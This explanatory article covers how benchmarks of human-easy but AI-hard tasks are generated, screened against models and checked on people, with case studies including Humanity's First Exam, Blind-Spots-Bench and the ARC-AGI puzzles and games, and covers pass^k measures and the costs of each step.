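# Automated generation of tasks that humans find easy and AI systems fail

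## What the tasks are and how one is generated

A human-easy task is one that most people without special training solve on the first try within a few minutes. Strong AI models still fail some of these tasks. In one, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and asked how many of those in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The answer is four. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 544 such questions, reports that models from more than one company failed it. Models of the same generation have helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Researchers often call this unevenness the "jagged frontier" of AI, because the tasks that models fail are not always the ones people find hard.

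Looking for such tasks by hand, by trying one question after another on a chatbot, is slow. Several groups have automated part or all of the search using scripts or language models.

### Two conditions

A task of this kind must have a high pass rate among people and a low one among models. Both rates should be measured, because neither can be safely inferred from the other. Someone who has just watched a good model miscount mugs will probably blame the model rather than the task, and a designer who finds a puzzle trivial will tend to assume that everybody does.

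Kelly and colleagues gave four people each of 315 questions that at least one model had failed and that reviewers had judged easy for people. On 64 of them, about a fifth, fewer than three of the four people answered correctly, so these questions were harder for people than the reviewers had thought. The researchers also ranked 19 kinds of question by human accuracy and by model accuracy, and the two rankings ran in roughly opposite directions (a Spearman rank correlation of −0.64, where −1 means exactly reversed and 1 means identical). People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which were among the easiest kinds for people. The writers had chosen all of these questions to make models fail, so the correlation does not describe tasks in general. But it is enough to show that one cannot measure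 how difficult a task is for models and assume it is equally difficult for people.

Designers also set different thresholds for what counts as easy for humans. Kelly and colleagues required three correct answers out of four. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes puzzles and games for comparing AI with people, describes a lower threshold in its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game counted as "easy for humans" if at least two of them finished every level. Six or more people solved many of the games, but meeting the threshold shows only that an untrained person can win, not that a given person probably will.

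Whether a task meets the model condition can change over time. When the foundation released its games in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting scored either 62.7% or 98.6%, depending on the harness, the software that shows a task to a model and carries out the model's actions. With one harness, the model carried forward only the notes it selected. The other preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in one game of six levels, no leading model got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with a harness that retained its reasoning. A failure may therefore be partly due to the software around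 the model, so a claim that models fail a task needs to include the name of the model, the date and the harness.

### One attempt or several

Pass rates also depend on how many attempts the measure counts. The usual measure, pass@1, is the share of single attempts that are correct. A stricter one, pass^k, is the probability that k attempts at the same task are all correct.

Suppose a model tries the mugs question six times and gets it right five times. Its pass@1 is 5/6, or 83%. To find pass^4, draw four of the six attempts at random and ask how often all four are correct, which happens only when the draw misses the one failure. In general, with c correct attempts out of n,

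pass^k = (c/n) × ((c − 1)/(n − 1)) × … × ((c − k + 1)/(n − k + 1)).

Here that gives 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/3, or 33%. (Raising 5/6 to the fourth power gives 48%, which would be correct if 5/6 were the model's true success rate. With only six attempts to go on, the formula above is the unbiased estimate.)

A model with a pass@1 of 83% can evidently count the mugs, but on this estimate it would give four right answers in a row only a third of the time. This distinction has become more important as models have improved. The five best models on Humanity's First Exam got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, so pass@1 hardly separates them, a problem testers call saturation. A measure that requires repeated success can keep separating them for longer.

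### Four steps

To generate many such tasks, someone has to propose each candidate, set its answer key, run it on models and test it on people. A script, a language model or a person can do some of these steps, but the three are not interchangeable.

Kelly and colleagues had people write their questions, but a short script could make thousands of questions about mugs. It would pick a number of mugs at random, scatter them over a drawn table, put steam above some of them and add the question. A program that produces many tasks of one kind from random numbers and a few settings is a generator. Tasks that all test the same thing in the same way form a task family, and each member of the family is an instance. The number of mugs could serve as a difficulty setting, a number that makes the generator's tasks longer or harder. With 300 mugs, more models would probably fail, but so would most people.

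A generator proposes only more of what its author had already thought of. New families need ideas, and the ideas can be the scarce part: the developers of the *ARC-AGI-3* games often found inventing a game harder than programming it. A person can supply the idea. So can a language model, which may write a single question, or the code for a whole generator or game. Some projects go further and let a program propose new candidates in the light of what a model has just failed. This is capability red-teaming, an automated search for things a model cannot do. (Red-teaming without the qualifier more often means a search for harmful outputs.)

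The answer key is the stored correct answer. The mug script sets the number of mugs without steam before it draws any, so its key is correct by construction. If a language model writes a task that it fails, it cannot supply the key by solving the task. It must build the task from the answer, as the script does, or else a program must compute the key or a person must work it out. Most of the image questions in Humanity's First Exam use pictures from Google's Gemini model. An image model told to draw four mugs without steam may draw five, so somebody has to count them. In a game, a win condition in the code replaces the key.

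Model screening means running candidates on one or more models and keeping those that they fail. A script can do nearly all of this, using a language model to compare loosely worded answers with the answer key. The main decision is how often models must fail a candidate for it to be kept. If the rule keeps any candidate with at least one failure in twenty attempts, a task that models get right 97% of the time has about a 46% chance of being kept (1 − 0.97^20 ≈ 0.46). A collection made under that rule will hold many tasks that models can usually do.

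Screening also tends to keep tasks with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers them correctly is marked as failing. If 20 of 1,000 candidate tasks have wrong keys and the model fails 2% of the rest, about 20 sound tasks survive screening, along with nearly all of the 20 faulty ones. About half of the model's apparent weaknesses are then mistakes by the task maker. This share grows as models improve, which is one reason that keys that are correct by construction are so useful.

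The human check gives the tasks to human participants to measure whether people find them easy. Neither a script nor a language model can do this, because even a model can only predict how people would do, and the check tests whether such predictions are true. The check is needed even when the answer key is correct, since the mug script might draw steam too faint for anyone to see. The work is slow and costs money by the hour. ARC Prize paid participants $115 for a 90-minute session in which they tried about nine games. Before bonuses, that is about $13 per attempt, or $130 for ten people to try one game. It therefore makes sense to run the human check late, on candidates that have already passed the cheaper steps.

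The yield of a step is the share of candidates that pass it. In the trial of 315 questions, the human check had a yield of 80%. The overall yield is the product of the yields of all the steps, so if screening kept one candidate in twenty and the human check kept 80% of those, each finished task would take 25 candidates.

### What the tasks are for

Developers use human-easy tasks to diagnose weaknesses. When a model fails a graduate physics problem, the cause might be a missing fact, an algebra mistake or a misread diagram. When it miscounts mugs, there are fewer possible causes. For this reason, Kelly and colleagues required each of their original questions to target a single ability. They also argue that people cannot safely build a model into automated or critical work unless they are confident it will do the simple parts every time.

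Websites use these tasks to keep out bots. A CAPTCHA (short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart") is a test made of warped letters or street photographs that a visitor must pass before opening an account. Automation is nearly essential because the site needs new instances for a great many visitors and must mark each answer immediately. The human and bot pass rates both matter commercially, because a person who fails may give up and leave, while a bot that passes one time in ten can keep trying unless the site limits its attempts.

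Another use of such tasks is to judge how far AI is from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with the breadth and adaptability of a human mind. The ARC Prize Foundation has organised its work around this use. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains the principle "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI". The human mind is the only existing proof that general intelligence is possible, so it is the natural reference point. Tests of expert skill can mislead, because a developer with unlimited training data can make a system skilled at a particular task without making it any better at learning new ones. The foundation therefore defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans.

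Its president, Greg Kamradt, offered a second definition, which he called observational, in an interview for Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel*. Under this definition, AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise a problem that people can solve and AI cannot. The foundation similarly wrote on an early web page for its games, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3*, that "we do not have AGI" as long as machines lag behind people.

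On this view, a high score on one test does not settle the matter, because people may still be able to make another test that models fail. The foundation's technical report describes the gap as a moving target that requires new versions as models improve. When GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the games in September 2026, ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but did not call the model AGI, noting that it had said at the launch that saturation would not prove AGI. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the foundation is now developing a successor, ARC-AGI-4, for release in early 2027.

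The cost of finding such a task supports a different inference. Suppose that AI ability is uneven, with weak spots scattered among the strengths. While there are many weak spots, a search finds them often and each finished task is cheap. As developers remove them, the same search has to test more candidates for every one that survives. If each candidate costs $1 to make and test, a finished task costs $10 when one in ten survives and $1,000 when one in a thousand does. A sustained rise in that cost would then show that the unevenness is disappearing, even if a determined searcher could still find a task occasionally.

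The two lines of thought can lead to different interpretations of the same discovery. If a human-easy task that AI fails took a year and a large budget to find, the foundation would count it as proof that AGI has not arrived. Under the cost inference, the year and the budget would matter more than the task's existence. Testing that inference requires comparable searches on successive models, with a record of the time and money each search took.

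## Questions written by people and screened against models

People wrote the questions in Humanity's First Exam, and models mainly screened and graded them, which makes the project a natural baseline for judging automated generators. Kelly and colleagues also published counts for most selection steps, so readers can see where questions were dropped.

The researchers began with posts on X and Reddit in which people showed new models making elementary mistakes. They added public lists of failures and some elementary reasoning exams to form a pilot set of 500 questions. Many of these questions mixed several skills, so the researchers could not tell from a wrong answer which skill was missing. They sorted the questions into 23 narrower abilities, such as counting objects, reversing a string or reading a simple chart, and wrote new questions for each.

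### The rules for writers

Each question had to test one ability and get at least one wrong answer in twenty attempts by AI models. In May and June 2026, the writers ran every candidate question four times on each of five models: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

This criterion is easy to meet, especially with a fast, cheap model on the panel. If Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answers a question correctly nine times in ten, it still has a 34% chance of failing at least once in four attempts (1 − 0.9^4). The question would then qualify even if the other four models always answered it correctly.

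Reviewers then gave each question three yes-or-no tags, and a question needed a yes on all three to pass. "Simplicity" meant that the task and the model's mistake were easy to explain. "Relatability" meant that common sense or ordinary perception was enough to solve it. "Shock value" meant that a failure would look absurd given the model's other abilities. Only relatability concerns whether people can do the task, and at this stage it was a reviewer's opinion.

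These rules produced 321 questions. It is unknown how many ideas the writers abandoned because all five models kept solving them, though the effort a search takes depends heavily on that number.

The writers used each of the 321 questions as a seed and added four variants with different names, wording or layout. The variants were meant to test the same ability at the same difficulty, though the answer could change. One published seed shows words in coloured letters and asks for the colour of the second letter of each word. Its variants ask for the third letter of each word on a neon sign, for every vowel in a phrase, and for the second consonant of each word on a whiteboard. A script would vary such a question by drawing new words and colours at random. The human writers changed more than that, and arguably too much, because finding the second consonant takes a step that finding the second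 letter does not.

At least one model on the panel also had to fail each variant. The panel now included Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. For six seeds, the writers could not produce four such variants. That left 315 families of five questions, or 1,575 in total.

### What the selection removed

| Stage | Families | Questions | Share of families kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds that met the writing rules | 321 | 321 | – |
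| Seeds with four variants that models failed | 315 | 1,575 | 98% |
| At least three of four people solved the seed | 251 | 1,255 | 80% |
| Quality audit | 136 | 680 | 54% |
| One variant fewer in each family | 136 | 544 | 100% |

For the human check, four people who had not written or reviewed the seed tried to solve each one independently. They had pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, but no calculator, search engine, character counter or copy-and-paste. They answered correctly 80.3% of the time and took a median of 1.5 minutes. About half of the seeds were solved by all four people, and another 29% by exactly three. Kelly and colleagues dropped the remaining fifth.

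A separate reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong answers to mistakes by the person answering rather than flaws in the question. Some of these mistakes were similar to ones that chatbots are criticized for. One question asked about an event that never happened, and three of the four people named a real treaty. Another asked for the capital letters in a sentence, and three of the four left one out or added one.

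The quality audit then removed 115 of the 251 remaining families, far more than the human check had. The faults were ambiguous questions or pictures, wrong answer keys, and variants that had drifted from their seed. The reviewer of the human answers had found almost nothing wrong, but had looked only at seeds, and two bad variants were enough to remove a family. Both seeds and variants had also been screened against models, which tends to keep faulty questions, evidently even when careful people write them by hand.

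Overall, 42% of the seeds survived. Three of the 23 abilities (analogies, reasoning about probability, and arithmetic with dates and times) lost all their families. Finally, the researchers removed one variant from each family, choosing one the audit had flagged or, if there was none, the redundant one that models solved most often.

Individual human answers were right 90.8% of the time on the 136 surviving seeds. This probably slightly overstates human accuracy, because the same answers determined which seeds were kept.

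### How the models did

Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models six times on each of the 544 questions, without tools. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. The test's main measure, which is much stricter, is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which equals the product of the four pass^4 values. On this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

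The models' mistakes are concentrated on a few questions. If every question carried the same 3% risk of a mistake, a model would answer correctly in all sixteen attempts only 61% of the time (0.97^16 ≈ 0.61), but the actual average is much higher. The pattern is clearest for GPT-6.2 Astra, which got 97.8% of single attempts right and would reach only 97.9% with four tries at each question. So it almost never solved about a dozen of the 544 questions and nearly always solved the rest.

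This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that leading models rarely fail elementary tasks for lack of capability. That conclusion is based on a lenient measure, under which a model passes a family if even one of its sixteen attempts succeeds. The top eleven models all scored 100%. But a model can pass this way and still be unable to answer one of the family's four questions. In one family on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three questions together had only 11 wrong answers. In the paper's own breakdown, about half of the average shortfall on the strict measure comes from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts.

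These questions are the best candidates for tasks that humans find easy and AI fails, but most of them were never tested on a panel of people, because the human check covered only seeds. For the top 12 models, the seed was the hardest question in about a quarter of the failing families, as expected by chance. In most of the others, the hardest question was a variant. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge this limit and respond that models fail seeds and variants at similar rates, but that doesn't show whether people find the variants easy.

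A few of the apparent failures may also be grading mistakes. A single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded every answer. Claude Fable 5.2 later reviewed the answers marked wrong and flagged about 3% as possibly correct. If these were spread evenly over the 18 models, each would have about nine. Nine hardly matters for a weak model with a thousand wrong answers, but it matters more for GPT-6.2 Astra, which had only 73.

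There is no human score on the strict measure either. On single attempts, 12 of the 18 models scored higher than people's 90.8% on the seeds. If people had a 9.2% chance of getting each answer wrong, independent of their other answers, they would get sixteen right in a row only about 21% of the time. Human mistakes surely cluster too, so the true figure is probably higher, but it could easily be lower than the best models' 85.8%. The results show that models are unreliable on some simple questions, but not whether people are more reliable.

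### How quickly the failures disappeared

None of the 18 models had been on the panel, and 16 of them came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions. The scores therefore say something about how long a hand-picked failure lasts. Kelly and colleagues also ran four of the five original panel models on the finished test, which makes a comparison possible:

| Panel model | Single attempts right | Later model from the same company | Single attempts right |
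|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.6% | Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.0% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.7% |

The writers finished their last variants in late July, and Google published the results on 24 November. In that time, the rate of wrong answers fell by a factor of roughly four to seven, depending on the company. GPT-5.5's score also confirms that the standard for including a question was low, since the model could already answer most of the questions it had helped select.

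Selection alone could produce part of this fall. The writers picked questions that the panel failed, so a new model with different weak spots would score higher even if it were no more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not on the panel but is older than GPT-6.2 Astra, got 87.2% right, less than three points above GPT-5.5. This is a rough check, but it suggests that most of the gain among OpenAI's models is real improvement. Selection also worked slightly in the other direction, because the researchers used answers from some of the evaluated models in the audit and in choosing which variants to remove.

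The newer models probably had not memorised the answers, because the questions were new and Google has still released only 28 of the 136 families. Developers may have trained on similar tasks, though, since they had also seen the embarrassing posts.

Google plans to keep the test difficult by asking more people for questions. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes a public contest, open until 15 December, for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. The prize is $50,000 in merchandise from Kaggle, the Google-owned platform that hosts the test. The contest brings in more ideas, but each submission still has to go through the same kind of selection.

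### Where people and models go wrong

The correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy comes from the 19 abilities with at least five candidate seeds. Broader groups show the same pattern. People were right on 76% of mathematical and symbolic questions, 77% of reasoning and language questions, and 84% of vision questions. Models showed the reverse order, from 98% on mathematical and symbolic questions down to 83% on vision. The human figures cover all 315 candidate seeds and the model figures only the 136 survivors, so only the order of the groups is comparable. The original five panel models also showed this reverse order on all 315 seeds.

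The way the writers worked probably explains some of this. Models are now good at manipulating text by rule, so a writer who wants one to fail has to make the string longer or the instruction more complicated, and then people start to make mistakes too. Pictures need less of this added difficulty. For example, a model can miscount overlapping keys on a ring that most people can still count. If so, the negative correlation partly reflects which kinds of easy tasks models still failed in mid-2026.

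Even among the surviving seeds, the questions that were easier for people were not easier for models. Models got 89% of attempts right on seeds that all four people had solved and 93% on seeds that only three had solved.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. The most common causes were misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Claude Fable 5.2 labeled the causes after reading one failed answer for each combination of model and question. People only spot-checked the labels, but a second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, chose the same cause in 84% of cases. In 40% of the failing combinations, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element.

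Extra reasoning did little to prevent failures on vision tasks. Lowering Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low reduced its score on the strict measure by 42.4 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but by only 3.1 points on vision. Presumably a model can catch a slip in a calculation by writing out the steps, but further reasoning about a picture does not help much if the model has misperceived it.

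This suggests that anyone building a generator should start with pictures. Humanity's First Exam acknowledges that its Gemini-generated images can contain visual artefacts and do not cover the full range of real photographs. It reports no sign that using these images favoured Google's models, since OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on the questions with images. People also did better on vision than on anything else, so artefacts cannot have spoiled many of the pictures.

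### Student questions from 2025

*Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller collection of questions from a graduate course on reasoning in AI at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne in Switzerland. In October 2025, each student had to propose five questions that looked easy for people but that leading chatbots failed. The researchers collected about 287 questions and kept 235 after removing duplicates, questions that models solved easily and questions that seemed too hard for people. Just under half contain only text, and the rest include a picture or ask the model to draw one.

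By 2026 the best model on the text questions, GPT-5.5, answered 84% of them correctly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 83.3%. These scores overstate how much models had improved in the few months since the students recorded the failures, because GPT-5, which was already available when the students wrote their questions, got 70.6% right in the same evaluation. Some students had probably seen an unlucky attempt or used a chatbot with less reasoning switched on. A better estimate of progress is the rise from 70.6% to 84% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or from 60.4% to 83.3% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is still quick.

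Models did worse on questions with pictures here too. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score on them, at 66.9%. No model reached 60% on counting objects in a picture, although there were only 21 such questions. When asked to draw something, the best image model succeeded 54.8% of the time.

Letting models run code had mixed effects on the text questions, many of which involve counting or repeating characters. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained nine points, but GPT-5.4 fell from 78.9% to 73.6%. Santelmo and colleagues found that models often wrote correct code and then miscopied the string from the question into it. Giving a model more tools does not necessarily remove simple failures and can apparently introduce new ones.

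Blind-Spots-Bench acknowledges a more serious weakness, which is that the students and researchers judged for themselves what people find easy, with no human check. In Humanity's First Exam a similar judgement proved wrong for about a fifth of the seeds, and some of the examples in Blind-Spots-Bench look more doubtful than those. One asks for non-zero integers a, b and c that satisfy an equation which simplifies to a^9 + b^9 = c^9. No such integers exist, by Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. A reader who recognises the theorem can answer at once, but most people without special training would not solve the problem in a few minutes. The paper adds that the students were mainly trying to defeat two particular models, so the collection may miss the weak spots of others.

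### Earlier contests between writers and models

The practice of writing questions against a live model is older than today's chatbots. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, gave online workers a short passage and asked for a sentence that was true, false or undecided given the passage, and that a language model would misjudge. At least two other people then had to confirm the right answer. The researchers trained a stronger model after each round and began again. On passages from Wikipedia, the share of sentences that fooled the model and passed the check fell from 18% in the first round to 7% in the third. The time needed for each success rose from 199 to 337 seconds, and the researchers raised the pay as the work became harder. (The average number of tries also doubled, from 3.4 to 7.4, but part of that rise may be due to a change in the rules, which allowed five tries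 at first and ten later.)

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, turned this method into an open platform on which writers looked for examples that a model would get wrong and another person would get right. They put the cost of a checked example in Adversarial NLI at about $1.00, against $0.50 and $0.64 in two earlier collections made without a model to beat, and they expected the cost to rise as models improved. They conceded that such a collection cannot account for models that do not yet exist. In Beat the AI, an earlier project they cite, writers facing stronger models took longer to find each valid question, and people did worse on those questions.

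## ARC puzzles and games made by hand and tested on people

Humanity's First Exam started from models' mistakes and then tested the questions on people. The ARC Prize Foundation instead designs puzzles and games that should be new to anyone who tries them. A game enters the test only after members of the public have finished it, and no particular language model has to fail it first.

### A grid puzzle

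The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after the same change. The solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. The grids have at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell is one of ten colours.

*ARC-GEN* (Moffitt, 2025) describes one of these puzzles. The "before" grid is a 15-by-15 cyan square with three pink rectangles on it, some with holes that show the cyan. In the "after" grid, every rectangle has a green border one cell wide and every hole is yellow. The solver sees two such pairs and then a third "before" grid. Someone who has spotted the rule only has to colour the cells carefully. The puzzle requires only a sense of what an object is and what lies inside it, not language or schooling.

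### Games without instructions

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell or sometimes undo a move. The player gets no explanation of what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and the later ones combine what the player has learned so far.

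ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes a few of these games. In ls20, the player carries a symbol across a map and must transform it on the way to match its destination. In vc33, the player shifts volume between objects until their levels reach set heights.

A model's score depends on how many actions it takes as well as which levels it completes. For each completed level, the foundation divides the number of actions a typical successful person needed by the number the model took, and squares the result. If a person needs 10 actions and the model takes 100, the model earns 1% for that level. A model that completes many levels this inefficiently could therefore still score close to zero. Later levels count for more than earlier ones.

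### How the foundation made the games

The foundation set up a small game studio and hired eleven developers, as its president, Greg Kamradt, explained in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*. A developer first wrote a half-page description of a game for the rest of the team to criticise, then built a prototype for colleagues to play. People who had never seen the game then tried it, and if they could not beat it, the developer reworked it.

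Each developer usually worked on three or four games at once, because ideas, code and testing progressed at different speeds. The team started with Unity, a commercial game engine, but found it too slow for simple pixel games and wrote its own engine in Python. The foundation also asked the public for more ideas on an early *ARC-AGI-3* web page.

The studio wanted every game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. To test whether two games in the set were too similar, the developers looked for a single program that could solve both. If it was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. Two instances from an ordinary generator would fail this test badly, since one program usually solves both. The studio also considered it a design mistake to make a single mechanic bigger or harder, as a difficulty setting does.

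Automation did help with checking. The foundation had released a few games in the summer of 2025 and held a contest for AI agents. The winner, which scored 12.58%, was a small neural network that learned which actions changed the picture and used this to guide its exploration. Some of the games were vulnerable to this kind of search, so for the final set, scripts played the games at random for up to a million steps and mapped the states a player could reach. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, random play was meant to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, although the tutorials could be easier. These scripts can find games that random play would win, but they cannot test whether a person would understand a game.

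### What the human study measured

ARC Prize tested its ARC-AGI-3 games on members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Its paper *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 458 people took part in 90-minute sessions and were paid about $130, plus $5 for each game they solved. The organisers did not select them for skill at puzzles and did not mention AI. Participants had the same information as the models about which actions were available, and got one attempt of up to 30 minutes at each game. They could restart a level but could not replay one they had completed.

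If fewer than two of a game's roughly ten players finished every level, the developers watched recordings to see where people got stuck. In total, people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, and roughly one candidate in three reached the final set. The studio may have dropped some of the others for reasons unrelated to the human testing.

The foundation has published the results for the 25 games that anyone can play. These six show the range:

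| Game | People who tried it | People who finished it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| cd82 | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| ls20 | 13 | 6 | 46% |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |

Of the 342 attempts on the public games, 145 (42%) succeeded. Only six of the 25 games were finished by more than half of their players. If the foundation had required three solvers out of four, as Kelly and colleagues did, only r11l would have passed.

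That comparison is somewhat unfair to the games, because a player has to clear between six and ten levels in one sitting. Many people who failed bp35 had understood much of it, since at least ten of the 14 cleared six or more of its nine levels. People got stuck much sooner in sp80, where half of the ten best runs ended after one or two levels. The payments may also have lowered the success rate, because some participants quickly abandoned difficult games to look for easier ones that would earn the $5. The foundation excluded the worst cases, but others may have given up a little early.

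ARC Prize deliberately made the public ARC-AGI-3 games easier than the 110 hidden ones, so people may well do worse on the hidden ones. Its *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that "Humans score 100%", but this means only that at least two people solved each game. No participant could have played all 135 games in 90 minutes. Most attempts at the public games failed, and the successful ones took a median of 8.1 minutes. Few of the public games are strictly easy for humans.

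### Scores since March 2026

At release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 0.5%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 0.2%. Kamradt said that models often mistook a game for a familiar one, such as Pac-Man or Battleships, and could not abandon that assumption. The successor models GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 also stayed below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

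The scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.8% for GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and 99.95% for GPT-6 on 2 September. GPT-6.2 reached 100% on 17 November.

The latest scores depend on the harness that preserves a model's hidden reasoning. Faisal reports that with the foundation's standard, notes-only harness, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 81.2%, the best so far. The launch scores came from a similarly bare set-up, so the rise from 0.5% to 81.2% in eight months is the fairer comparison.

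ARC Prize found that, with the more generous harness, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. This surprised the foundation, which had expected even models that could win to need far more exploration than people. The best models now finish essentially all of the semi-private games, which are harder than the public games on which most human attempts failed. ARC-AGI-3 therefore no longer supplies tasks that people do better than the best AI systems.

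Lukas Donkers, the first developer hired for the games, had told Push to Talk that only a completely new kind of system would master them, and that no large lab would do so by adding money and compute. A commercial model from a large lab, OpenAI, mastered them within half a year of their release. OpenAI has not published enough about how it built the model to show whether Donkers was also wrong about the need for a new kind of system.

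The two earlier versions used grid puzzles and lasted longer. The 85% mark, which the foundation set for its grand prize on those versions, gives a rough comparison:

| Version | Released | Leading model above 85% | Time people needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | December 2024 | about 30 seconds a puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | by June 2026 | about 5 minutes a puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | September 2026 | about 8 minutes a game |

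The December 2024 result came from OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.5% using a very large amount of computing, according to an announcement by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024). The first version lasted about five years, the second at most 15 months, and the third a little over five months. The human times are not strictly comparable, because a whole game is a larger task than a puzzle. Still, the designers seem to have found it difficult to make puzzles harder for models without making them slower for people.

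### Programs that imitate the puzzles

Chollet spent months making the original ARC examples by hand, and each puzzle has only a few. Researchers have written programs that generate more examples for these puzzles.

Hodel (2024), in *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation*, wrote a generator for each of the 400 training puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. Each generator is a program, typically about 40 lines long, that makes new pairs of "before" and "after" grids for its puzzle. Each puzzle also has a verifier, a separate program that applies the puzzle's rule to the "before" grid. The collection, called RE-ARC, keeps a new pair only if the verifier and the generator produce the same "after" grid. For a typical puzzle, it can produce about 1,000 different verified pairs a second.

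RE-ARC also has a difficulty setting. The user chooses a range between 0 and 1, and the generator draws each quantity, such as the number of rows or the number and size of objects, from the matching part of the values the puzzle allows. If a grid can have from 1 to 30 rows, for instance, a range of 1/3 to 1 gives between 10 and 30. Hodel calls this control brittle, partly because the quantities interfere with each other. For example, a small grid has no room for many objects.

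Moffitt, who works at Google, later wrote a second set of generators called ARC-GEN for the same 400 puzzles. The one for the pink rectangles shows how the answer key comes out correct by construction:

1. The program draws a random width, height and position for each of three rectangles, and starts again if they are too close together.
2. It places holes inside some of the rectangles, again at random. If the holes cover too few cells in total, it makes a new attempt.
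3. It paints both grids at the same time. Rectangles are pink in both, while a hole is cyan in the "before" grid and yellow in the "after" grid. Only the "after" grid gets green borders.

Moffitt found that writing such a generator was usually much easier than writing a solver. For every puzzle, he also recorded the settings that reproduce Chollet's original examples exactly, which shows that the generator covers at least those cases.

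ARC-GEN stays close to the original puzzles, whereas Hodel wanted RE-ARC to have more variety. RE-ARC's version of the rectangle puzzle changes the number of rectangles, their colours and the size of the grid. It is partly a matter of judgement whether this is still the same puzzle, since two examples cannot show whether the rectangles have to be pink. That judgement affects how solution programs score. When Moffitt tested programs from BARC, another project that generates ARC-style puzzles, they had a success rate of 3.7% on RE-ARC's examples and 100% on ARC-GEN's.

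People may also struggle with the wider versions. Hodel aimed for examples that most people familiar with the originals could solve within three guesses, but did not guarantee that people could solve them at all. The verifier confirms only that the answer follows from the rule, not that anyone would see the rule in a crowded grid.

This hardly matters for the generators' main uses so far. *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment of the kind Hodel had in mind, in which 302 separate models were each trained on 400 RE-ARC examples of one puzzle and tested on further examples of the same puzzle. Google used ARC-GEN in its 2025 Code Golf Championship, where contestants wrote the shortest program they could for each puzzle. A program that stored the right answers to Chollet's few examples would have passed a check against those alone, so the organisers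 generated 100,000 new examples. Neither use was an attempt to find tasks that are easy for people but that strong models fail. ARC-AGI-1 would now be a poor source of such tasks, since the best models score 98.5% on it.

### Why the test sets are still made by hand

One reason for making ARC puzzles by hand dates from the first version. *Neural-guided, Bidirectional Program Search for Abstraction and Reasoning* (2021) explains that hand construction was meant to stop developers from reverse-engineering the process that made the puzzles. If a single script had produced them all, a developer could reconstruct it, generate unlimited practice puzzles and train a system on them. RE-ARC shows that people can reverse-engineer handmade puzzles too, but Hodel had to write 400 separate programs to do it, and they cover only the published puzzles.

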